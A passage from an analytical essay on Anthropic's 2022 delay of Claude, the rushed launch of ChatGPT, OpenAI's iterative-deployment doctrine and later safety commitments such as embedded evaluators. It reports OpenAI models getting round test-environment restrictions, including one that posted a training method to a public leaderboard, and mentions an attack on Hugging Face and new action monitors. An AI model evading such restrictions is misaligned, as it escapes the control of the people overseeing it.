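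Later accounts put more emphasis on the risk of a race with rivals. According to Time magazine's 2024 profile of Anthropic, the company finished training Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back both to do more safety testing and to avoid a dangerous race. In early 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that Anthropic had delayed Claude by "roughly six months" because it was unsure of the model's safety and unsure whether it wanted to "kick off a race" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Ben Mann, another co-founder, said in an interview that year that they had feared "too much acceleration". Amodei went further on a podcast in February 2026, saying that an early release might have started an arms race and left too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported.

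The founders broadly agree about the reason for the delay, but the dates are harder to reconcile. The delay could be measured from when the model finished training or from when Anthropic could first have released it. It could end with ChatGPT's launch, after which the race Anthropic had wanted to avoid starting was already under way, or with Claude's release on 14 March 2023.

| Assumed start of the delay | Time until ChatGPT | Time until Claude's release |
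|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 (March to May), when Anthropic says it trained Claude | 6 to 9 months | 9½ to 12½ months |
| Summer 2022 (June to August), Time's date for the end of training | 3 to 6 months | 6½ to 9½ months |
| Mid-September 2022, six months before Claude's release | 2½ months | 6 months |

Amodei was probably counting to Claude's release, since he said that Anthropic had delayed "the release of that model". If so, Anthropic could have launched in mid-September. This is consistent with the earlier dates for training, because a newly trained model may well need a few months of testing and further work. It would also mean that Anthropic gave up a head start of about eleven weeks over ChatGPT, and that more than half of the six months came after ChatGPT's launch, when the race had already begun.

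All these accounts rely on statements by Anthropic or its founders and date from after ChatGPT's success. Amodei also had a reason to stress the sacrifice at the Council on Foreign Relations, because his interviewer had just suggested that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing.

There is some independent evidence that the chatbot existed. People familiar with OpenAI's decision remember hearing about Anthropic's chatbot in November 2022. Anthropic's researchers had also described a conversational assistant trained with human feedback in a paper that April, before anybody knew how valuable a chatbot would be. Neither fact shows why Anthropic kept Claude private. Helen Toner praised the delay in a paper she co-wrote in 2023, which is notable because she was then on the board of OpenAI, a rival, but she was judging the decision from outside Anthropic. Emails or minutes from 2022 would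 be much better evidence of Anthropic's reasons, but none are public.

### Other possible reasons for the delay

Tom Brown, another co-founder, gave a more practical reason when he discussed Claude's origins on Lightcone Podcast's *Anthropic Co-founder* (August 2025). According to an automated summary by Summify, Anthropic built a version of Claude for the workplace messaging app Slack in mid-2022. It held back a public launch because it was uncertain about the effect on society and because its infrastructure for serving users was underdeveloped. An automated summary is poor evidence of what Brown said, but the infrastructure reason is plausible for a small company that had never run a consumer product.

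Anthropic's conduct after ChatGPT's release also suggests that restraint was not the only reason for the delay. If Claude had been ready for the public in November and only the fear of starting a race had held it back, Anthropic could have launched it in December. Anthropic took 15 weeks, whereas Google announced Bard in less than ten. Some of the 15 weeks may have gone into safety work, since ChatGPT's release did not resolve Anthropic's doubts about its own model. But Anthropic probably also had a good deal of ordinary engineering left to do.

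The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested heavily in Anthropic, is a weaker explanation. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, months after Anthropic had decided to hold Claude back, so the collapse cannot explain the original decision. It might have affected the company's plans that winter, but no public evidence connects the two. A general shortage of money could have either encouraged or discouraged a release, because it would have made paying customers more attractive but a free chatbot, which costs money with every answer, less attractive.

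### Whether word of Claude hurried ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free chatbot built on an existing model, GPT-3.5. It had a million users within five days, according to the Atlantic article quoted in Willison (2023), and soon became the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI*.

ChatGPT's launch was a sudden change of plan. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) reported that in mid-November an executive told OpenAI staff to release a chatbot in two weeks. The order confused some of them, because they had been working all year towards GPT-4, a much better model. According to the Khaleej Times reprint of the article, GPT-4 was nearly ready, and the plan had been to release it in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. Roose wrote about ten weeks after the launch, when people had had little time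 to revise their accounts of it.

Journalists have since linked the change to Anthropic at least twice. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT partly because it had heard that Anthropic had a chatbot. They had interviewed ten current and former OpenAI employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The saga at OpenAI*. In June 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* made the stronger claim, attributed to four people familiar with the matter, that Altman "immediately" ordered staff to speed up a competing product when OpenAI learned of Anthropic's project.

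According to the full Reuters report, as printed by Daily Sabah, some OpenAI employees were already building a "super-assistant", and John Schulman, one of the company's founders, was working separately on a chat interface. At one point officials considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. Then, in mid-November, OpenAI heard the rumours about Anthropic. One of the four recalled that the company suddenly had to release a chatbot within two weeks.

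These reports agree on the timing, but they may not be independent, since Reuters' four anonymous sources could include people who had already spoken to The Atlantic. Reuters also published three and a half years after the event, when OpenAI and Anthropic were openly feuding and racing to sell shares. Still, OpenAI's employees had little reason to invent the claim that ChatGPT began as a reaction to a competitor, since it doesn't obviously flatter their company.

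Altman had heard only a rumour. It is unclear from public reports where it came from, or whether it was that Anthropic had a chatbot or that Anthropic was about to release one. People who follow AI safety have also repeated a more specific story, that somebody at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. This is hearsay, and one person who repeated it thought there was only about a 30 per cent chance that such a demonstration explained much of ChatGPT's development.

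### Other explanations for the timing

OpenAI's executives have given reasons for launching ChatGPT that are unrelated to Anthropic. Forbes reported in February 2023, in a passage quoted in Willison (2025), that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to concentrate on tools for particular fields. It returned to the idea that November because staff had not taken to those tools and because products such as Stable Diffusion were exciting people about AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it". If Stable Diffusion did influence the decision, OpenAI was reacting to a company that had released its model openly, as well as to Anthropic, which was keeping its model private.

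Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told CNBC that executives spent a whole meeting, weeks before the launch, debating whether to release ChatGPT at all, according to OODA Loop. Some doubted that it was worth their time, and the company was short of the chips needed to run it, but Lightcap remembered Altman as an advocate of "just trying it".

OpenAI's low expectations for ChatGPT count somewhat against the idea that it was racing Anthropic. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview", and Liam Fedus, one of its makers, recalled that it "couldn't even do arithmetic", according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. A company that expected so little was hardly trying to capture a huge market before Anthropic did. It might still have wanted to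 avoid being second, particularly to former colleagues. Releasing an existing model with a simple chat window was an easy way to avoid that.

Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, testified in a 2026 court case that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication with the board, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. OpenAI may have failed to tell the board because it was rushing, or because it thought the launch was too minor to mention.

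Most of these explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the decision. OpenAI had a chatbot because its staff had been building one, and it released the chatbot to the public because Altman liked to try things and the alternatives had disappointed. This does not explain why the company suddenly had to launch in two weeks when it could have waited for GPT-4. The rumour about Anthropic is the best explanation on record for the rush, although Stable Diffusion's popularity may have added to the pressure. The rumour probably brought ChatGPT forward, perhaps by three and a half months if OpenAI would otherwise have kept to March.

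### What the delay did to the race

OpenAI changed course and hurried to launch ChatGPT because it was alarmed that Anthropic could release Claude at any moment. Anthropic had decided to postpone that release. OpenAI gained from the change, but it was responding to a possible launch rather than exploiting Anthropic's restraint. If OpenAI had known of Anthropic's decision and believed it, it would have had less reason to hurry.

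Anthropic had announced nothing, so its restraint could not reassure anyone. Similarly, firms in Fudenberg and Koh's race model find it harder to hold back when they cannot see what the other is doing. But OpenAI would have learned from an announcement that a capable chatbot was possible and that the market was still empty, and Anthropic could still have changed its mind the next week.

Amodei's claim that the world "probably" gained a few months from the delay depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Anthropic had launched Claude in mid-September and it had caused the same excitement as ChatGPT, the race would have started eleven weeks earlier than it did. If Claude had been ready by the beginning of summer, the gain was closer to six months. But building Claude at all may have made the race start earlier, because OpenAI might have waited until March if it had had no rumour of a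 rival chatbot to react to.

Anthropic had accepted from the start that its safety research might hasten the deployment of dangerous technology. It acknowledged this risk in its 2023 essay, but argued that safety researchers need large, advanced models because some dangers appear only in such models and some safety methods work only on them. In 2022 it tried to limit the risk by building the model and keeping it private. This could prevent a race only if competitors didn't find out, and a working chatbot was hard to keep secret from OpenAI, where all of Anthropic's founders had worked.

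### Claude's release in March 2023

Anthropic announced Claude on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Roth reported in *Google-backed Anthropic launches Claude, an AI chatbot that’s easier to talk to* that Claude could do much of what ChatGPT could, and that Anthropic thought it less likely than some competitors to produce harmful answers. Businesses had to apply for access, and the general public had to wait until July.

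Six days earlier, Anthropic had written that it had begun to deploy Claude because the model was no longer so far from the "public state of the art". The wording suggests that Anthropic still considered Claude somewhat better than anything the public could use. Amodei later said that Anthropic could release its model because someone else had already started the arms race.

This was a relative standard, like the one AI21 Labs had used for its text generator in 2019. Anthropic needed to show only that releasing Claude would now add less to what was already available, not that Claude had become safer since 2022. ChatGPT's release was most of the reason Claude met that standard. Anthropic fell behind in public and then released its model, as the ratchet theory predicts, but it had not promised to wait any longer than this, so it is hard to say that it gave up its restraint under pressure. It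 also never had to decide what to do if no competitor launched, and its founders have not said how long they would have waited.

### What the delay cost Anthropic

Amodei has called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that", according to NDTV. He had told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic "arguably had the opportunity" to achieve ChatGPT's success itself. Reuters estimated that Anthropic then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI.

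The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic gives a rough upper limit on what Anthropic lost by delaying Claude. In December 2025, Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* put OpenAI at 800 million monthly users and a projected $20 billion in revenue for the year, and Anthropic at 20 million users and $7 billion. If an earlier Claude would have taken ChatGPT's place entirely, Anthropic had lost about 780 million users and $13 billion in annual revenue by then. If being first accounts for only a tenth of the difference, the lost revenue was $1.3 billion, and there is no good way to choose between these estimates.

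The figures are also unreliable. The same article cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic could have $4.2 billion in sales that year, well below the $7 billion in the article's table. The companies count revenue differently too. Anthropic includes money it passes on to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI reports what is left after paying Microsoft, so a simple comparison makes Anthropic look closer to OpenAI than it is.

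Anthropic might not have become the leading consumer company even with an eleven-week head start. It may not have been able to serve the millions of people who wanted ChatGPT, and it could not have foreseen that demand, which surprised even OpenAI. Anthropic later concentrated on business customers, which explains part of the difference in user numbers. OpenAI also had later successes that the delay did not cause, such as its early results with reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering). Reuters reported that Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models in late 2024 after seeing those results.

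Anthropic later recovered much of whatever ground it lost through the delay. A powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, shifted the competition in its favour in late 2025, and by the following spring OpenAI's managers were reassuring employees who were demoralised by Anthropic's growth. Amodei also credits the delay with having "set the culture of the company", which may have helped Anthropic to attract researchers who cared about safety. Nobody has measured that benefit, which would have to be subtracted from any estimate of Anthropic's losses.

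## Iterative deployment, the lesson OpenAI drew

In 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a precaution. By 2022, when Google and Anthropic were keeping their chatbots private, OpenAI had come to believe that it learned more about safety by releasing models. Under its doctrine of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases successive models early so that it and the rest of society can learn from how people use them. The doctrine gave OpenAI a safety argument for launching products such as ChatGPT. It came under serious strain only in 2026, when OpenAI's models began causing trouble before the public had access to them.

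### From GPT-2 to a doctrine

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) set out the approach after almost two years of offering access to GPT-3. The company analysed a model's risks before release, offered the model to a small group first, piloted unfamiliar uses, monitored customers and reviewed what had gone wrong. It did not recommend this approach to every developer or for every system.

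In February 2023, OpenAI extended these lessons to AGI, which it describes as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition to such systems would be better than a sudden one. It hoped that releasing less powerful versions along the way would keep developers from having only "one shot to get it right".

Two years later, OpenAI applied the doctrine to its own past in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It said it used to expect AI to go from solving toy problems to changing the world in a single leap. On that view, developers could practise for the leap only by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now regarded AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It concluded that deployment helped safety, because developers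 could make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

This is a fair account of the GPT-2 decision, though Clark also defended that decision as practice for later models. But the account overstates the break with 2019, because staged release was already a way of learning in steps. The main difference is that under iterative deployment, the lessons from one model can change how OpenAI trains the next. OpenAI had already trained the largest GPT-2 when it published the smallest, so its studies could affect when it released the largest model but not the model itself.

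### The argument and its premises

Across these documents, OpenAI's case depends on four premises:

1. Developers cannot foresee in a laboratory how people will misuse a model.
2. Gradual exposure gives people and institutions time to adapt.
3. Smaller steps between models bring smaller surprises.
4. Waiting lets progress build up out of sight, so a late release comes as a sudden jump.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is good evidence that misuse is hard to foresee. The company had worried most about political disinformation, so it limited the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study then showed that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading material might be the greater danger. It stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, including some who were advertising dubious medical products and others who were acting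 out racist fantasies. OpenAI had foreseen spam as early as 2019, but it could not have known how common each kind of misuse would be without real customers.

OpenAI also used these lessons to improve later models. It had filtered GPT-3's training data less thoroughly than it could have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project. It later built classifiers to detect hate speech, violence and other banned content, and used them to clean the training data for newer models.

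All this evidence came from a model behind an API, where OpenAI could vet applications and watch what customers did. It therefore supports small, monitored releases much better than wide ones, and hardly supports publishing weights. OpenAI could also count only the misuse it detected.

It is harder to show that gradual exposure helps society adapt. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander explains that the idea is attractive because people can prepare better for superintelligence if they have concrete AI systems to think about. ChatGPT did make millions of people think about AI. But developers had been using GPT-3 for more than two years by then, and their access had done little to prepare the public, since ChatGPT still shocked almost everyone else.

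Knowing about a danger does not protect people from it. More than a year after Stable Diffusion's release, the Internet Watch Foundation was still finding thousands of criminal images made with AI. Society also needs time to adapt between releases. In September 2026, OpenAI was already deciding whether to release a successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had released less than a month earlier. Mowshowitz complained in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the release cycle had become too fast.

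Frequent releases do not guarantee small steps in capability. OpenAI released GPT-4 only 15 weeks after ChatGPT, yet on a simulated bar exam GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10 per cent of test takers and GPT-4 in the top 10 per cent. A developer that has trained a far better model cannot make the step smaller by releasing it promptly.

A model's behaviour can also change abruptly. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models gave up when they met a restriction in their test environment, but a model built for very long tasks often looked for a way round it. OpenAI had already said in its 2025 post that lessons from earlier models were useful but not definitive.

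If a developer keeps improving its models in private, the public does eventually meet all the progress at once. But the argument for gradual release assumes that releases do not affect the pace of progress. Suppose a company's best model improves by 2 points a month on some scale. If the company releases a model every three months, the public meets steps of 6 points instead of a single step of 24 at the end of the year. But if the releases attract enough money and competition to raise the pace to 3 points a month, society has to adapt to 36 points of progress in a year instead of 24. The steps are still fairly small, at 9 points each.

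Halting training can cause a different kind of jump, called a compute overhang. Chips keep improving and accumulating during the halt, so when it ends, developers can train much larger models at once. In its 2023 essay, copied on the Alignment Forum as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI gave this as one reason to prefer that AGI arrive soon and develop slowly from there. The argument matters for a halt of several years, but not two weeks. Successful products give companies a reason to buy more chips, so releasing early may increase the supply of computing power that makes an overhang possible.

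### GPT-4's months of testing

GPT-4's release falls between GPT-2's and a prompt release. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the company spent the intervening months evaluating the model, attacking it to find weaknesses, and improving the model and its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that these safeguards prevented only certain kinds of misuse.

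The wait of about seven months was nearly as long as the staged release of GPT-2, but this time OpenAI could correct the model before the public used it. OpenAI also released ChatGPT during the wait, so people could get used to a chatbot based on a weaker model while the stronger one was still in testing. The doctrine recommends almost exactly this, although OpenAI seems to have done it partly by accident. It had considered launching its assistant with GPT-4, but hurried the launch because of the rumour about Anthropic.

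It is unclear how much of the seven months was restraint and how much was ordinary product work. No public evidence shows that a rival changed its plans because of the wait, which few outsiders could have known about. OpenAI lost little by waiting, because ChatGPT was gaining customers in the meantime. Anthropic had no such product on the market when it held back Claude, so its delay was commercially riskier.

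### Objections, and OpenAI's replies

Releases also help and provoke competitors. OpenAI might have learned a good deal from ChatGPT's users, but the release also showed its rivals that the public wanted chatbots. ChatGPT's success hurried Google into announcing Bard and removed Anthropic's main reason for withholding Claude.

An accident in 2026 left an unusually exact record of how quickly rivals can use what they see. OpenAI was testing its long-running model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to adjust the learning rate during training, got round a restriction and posted its result on a public website. OpenAI quickly removed the post, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited the method, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak revealed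 a training method, so it gave away more than a release that lets people use a model without seeing how it works.

OpenAI anticipated the objection in 2023, when it wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment, including "accelerating an unsafe race", outweighed the benefits. It did not say how it would recognise that point. Google had already rushed to announce Bard, so OpenAI arguably had some evidence of a race when it published this. OpenAI also suggested that developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came sooner. That may be right, but a release that provokes competitors can also make them less willing to cooperate.

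The doctrine also suits OpenAI's business, as The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* pointed out. In 2022, OpenAI argued that safety and commercial success often go together. It had originally trained its InstructGPT models to follow users' intentions as a way to make progress on alignment, and customers overwhelmingly preferred them to the original GPT-3. It had limited how fast customers could send requests in order to curb spam, but the limits also helped customers control their spending. OpenAI admitted that safety and commercial success would sometimes conflict. For instance, more powerful systems might take longer to test, which would delay profits.

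OpenAI has also defended wide access on political grounds. In *Built for broad benefit*, it argues that the future will be safer if power is widely distributed and more people can help society become resilient. This is a serious reason to worry about a few companies keeping the best models to themselves, although this argument too supports what OpenAI would want to do commercially.

OpenAI's belief in iterative deployment could be both profitable and true. A better test of its sincerity is whether it still puts safety first when doing so costs money, and for years it rarely had to choose between the two. In *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, OpenAI explained that its models' limitations had so far made it confident that they were safe to deploy, given the risks the framework covered, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Because the models could not yet make very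 serious mistakes, OpenAI could learn from their mistakes with little harm.

The hardest case for the doctrine is a model that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone misuses it, because developers can learn from the catastrophe only if they and enough other people survive it. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 post that if a model became too dangerous for general release, the company might keep it in a secure setting, give it only to trusted users, or release tools developed by the AI instead of the AI itself. OpenAI also wrote, in *AI progress and recommendations*, that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them.

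In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz doubts that such restrictions would last. He argues that OpenAI will face severe competitive pressure to loosen human control of its AI agents, because people will gain an advantage by giving AI more autonomy. His objection applies to any unilateral restriction, even if OpenAI is sincere.

Restricting release also does not prevent harm that occurs before release. A model with access to tools can break into someone else's systems while it is still in training, when the company has no users to learn from and may be the only one watching.

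### What changed in 2026

OpenAI at first took its troubles in 2026 as support for the doctrine. In July it reported that its long-running model had behaved in ways its usual tests had not caught. Only some employees had access, and OpenAI was monitoring them. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that assessed whole sequences of actions instead of each action separately. It then restored limited access and said the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

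This conclusion was fair in one respect, because OpenAI had found the problems by using the model. But in this version of iterative deployment the users were OpenAI's employees rather than the public, and the model had still acted outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face the same month was a much more serious example of harm before release. In August OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable.

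OpenAI then had to choose between wide access and caution with Astra. It was the first model that OpenAI placed in its Critical category for cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

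OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations in September and planned to admit paying ChatGPT customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the strongest cyber features for trusted testers and trained the model to refuse more requests. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work too, and its willingness to inconvenience paying customers is better evidence of sincerity than anything in its earlier essays.

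On 28 September OpenAI went further, proposing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use to show that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", since each new level of ability can bring behaviour nobody predicted.

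*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the process should work. The training team explains why its alignment training, containment and monitoring are good enough. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior managers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. If staff do not respond in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

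OpenAI's own managers hold the veto over a training run, and they also have commercial reasons to let it continue. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. But by November OpenAI was also requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and before it moved from internal use to release. OpenAI admitted in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the new requirements slowed its releases.

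On releases, OpenAI has amended its doctrine without contradicting it. Restricting Astra's cyber features to trusted testers was one of the exceptions it had described in 2025. OpenAI had even provided for some restraint before release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that models in the Critical category would need safeguards during development as well as before deployment. OpenAI's 2023 essay suggested that independent reviewers might one day need to approve training runs before they began.

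The safety-case rule is a bigger change because it reverses the burden of proof. Under iterative deployment, OpenAI could go ahead with a model it considered safe enough and correct problems as they appeared. The new rule requires the team to show that a training run is safe enough before continuing it. This contradicts the 2025 post's suggestion that unusual caution makes sense mainly if AI progress comes in a sudden leap. Even gradual progress can produce a model whose first serious mistake would cause unacceptable harm.

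The change also weakens the argument that iterative deployment helps society adapt. OpenAI still learns in steps, but more of those steps now take place inside the company, where the public cannot learn from or adapt to them. The longer OpenAI tests a model in private, the larger the jump the public faces when it is released. OpenAI can reduce this problem by publishing its findings, and its guidelines require it to disclose the results of investigations into serious incidents. However, reading a report prepares people less well than using the model would.

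OpenAI has ruled out learning by trial and error for at least one kind of research. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company said in September that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human involvement, until it can be done safely. The same month, Jakub Pachocki wrote in a post for OpenAI that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that broader interventions were necessary.

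Altman and Greg Brockman later proposed safety thresholds that every leading developer would have to meet before building more capable systems. According to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and said its own pauses had hurt its competitive position.

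## The race to the top, the lesson Anthropic drew

OpenAI trusted in early releases, while Anthropic trusted in what Amodei calls the race to the top, the idea that a leading company with good safety practices prompts its rivals to adopt them. He says Anthropic has believed this for many years, but that he has learned repeatedly how much better it works when the company is at the frontier. By that standard, delaying Claude in 2022 was a poor way to influence rivals, because Anthropic gave up a chance to lead and they could not see the example it was setting.

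### How one company's example could spread

The fullest account of the mechanism comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published on 30 November. He describes several ways in which Anthropic can influence its rivals:

- It publishes its safety methods, and other companies copy them.
- Its responsible practices attract researchers. When a recruit accepts an offer because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.
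- Customers and the press sometimes apply similar pressure.
- It publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help the public to oversee the whole industry.

Publishing a method makes it easier to adopt, which may be enough for a technique that costs little to use. It won't persuade a rival to postpone a profitable launch. A rival will do that only if it loses something by going ahead, and in theory it would lose good researchers to a more careful competitor. In Askell and colleagues' terms, that loss lowers the payoff for defecting against the careful competitor.

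The evidence for the recruiting effect is Amodei's experience. He has recruited from thousands of candidates and is well placed to notice such an effect, but he names neither the practices nor the companies, so nobody else can check his claim. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other company a false impression of what researchers want. Restraint can also drive researchers away, as it did when Shazeer and De Freitas left Google because it would not release their chatbot.

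Amodei admits that although a leading company has more influence over other companies, being ahead also speeds up the field. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading.

### From holding back to Claude 3

Anthropic's first two public models were weaker than GPT-4, which was consistent with its stated wish not to speed up progress. On 4 March 2024, it released Claude 3 and said the largest version, Opus, outperformed its competitors' models on most standard tests. It also said that model intelligence was nowhere near its limits and promised frequent updates.

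Opus did not advance the frontier by much, if at all. It clearly beat GPT-4, then a year old, on a test of graduate-level science questions, but only narrowly elsewhere. By some comparisons, a newer version of GPT-4 was still better. But Anthropic was evidently no longer trying to stay behind, and people who had supported the company because they expected it to do so began to argue about whether it had broken a promise.

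Nobody has produced a written promise, but Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic, believed that Amodei had committed the company not to advance the frontier meaningfully. Another person, who discussed this with Amodei in October 2022, came away thinking that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to release something better. In a March 2022 podcast interview, Amodei said that Anthropic should not race ahead or build much bigger models than other developers, but should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the best.

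Anthropic gave prospective investors a different message in a pitch deck that leaked in 2023, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The two messages could both be true if Anthropic meant to keep its best model private, or to leave newcomers behind while staying level with OpenAI. Some critics doubted that investors would put in billions of dollars on those terms. Others pointed out that OpenAI had raised even more while telling investors to treat their money as a kind of donation.

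Anthropic employees who joined the argument denied that the company had made any commitment. One had looked into its strategy before working there and never got the impression that it would stay behind. As he understood it, Anthropic meant to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities where safety research required it. He was probably right that Anthropic had not bound itself. But several people with good access to Amodei had formed roughly the impression that it would stay behind, and there is little sign that the company tried to correct them.

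The policy Anthropic wrote down in September 2023 allowed it to advance as fast as its safeguards could keep up. Until Claude 3 was released, many people did not notice the difference between this condition on leading and a promise not to lead.

The dispute also exposes a weakness in the recruiting mechanism, which is that a reputation for caution can attract good engineers whether or not the lab deserves it. Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic instead of OpenAI in 2023 because he thought Anthropic would stay behind the frontier, and told OpenAI so. He would have been urging OpenAI to copy a practice that Anthropic did not have.

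### Safety frameworks after September 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first safety framework from a major developer. A safety framework ties a model's capabilities to the safeguards its developer must have in place. OpenAI said in October that it would write one and published its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic's two main rivals had therefore followed it within eight months, as would be expected in a race to the top.

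But governments were asking for much the same thing. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including how they would scale up capabilities responsibly. OpenAI announced its plan the week before that summit. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies each promised to write one. Imitation of Anthropic would not by itself explain why the two companies published when they did.

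METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models and was then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea and was recommending it to other developers. Anthropic contributed a finished example from a working company, which made it harder for a competitor to tell officials that such a policy was impractical. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic influenced the content of its rivals' frameworks and governments influenced the timing. Without internal plans from before September 2023, nobody can rule out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have written frameworks anyway. A framework also demands little of a developer until a model reaches one of the framework's limits, so the spread of frameworks is weak evidence that rivals would copy more demanding restraint.

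### Embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic made a promise that would be more burdensome for its rivals to copy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems, similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic made the commitment unilaterally, but he also called on governments to make other frontier companies match it.

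On 12 September, without waiting for a government to act, Altman pledged that OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. The pledge is a clear case of matching because Altman was responding directly to Amodei and committed to the same measure.

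Both companies were also reacting to the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei gave two reasons for his essay: the attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. OpenAI had already let two outside groups investigate the attack. Apollo Research, which studies AI models that deceive their developers, explained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that nobody could have caught such an incident by testing a finished model, because it arose much earlier in development. Other evaluators had already made the same criticism of late testing. Anthropic was the first to accept a demand that outsiders had been making for some time, and it did so when OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to agree.

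The White House then took up the idea. In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. Elon Musk, who leads SpaceXAI, had responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that he had not backed any specific policy. In his case, the government got a commitment that Anthropic's example had not.

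### What the two companies gave their evaluators

Amodei's proposal was demanding, and Anthropic and OpenAI both initially sought a large say over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more flexible during its negotiations with METR and announced their agreement on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares the terms of OpenAI's agreements, as described in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, with those of Anthropic's agreement with METR.

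| | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
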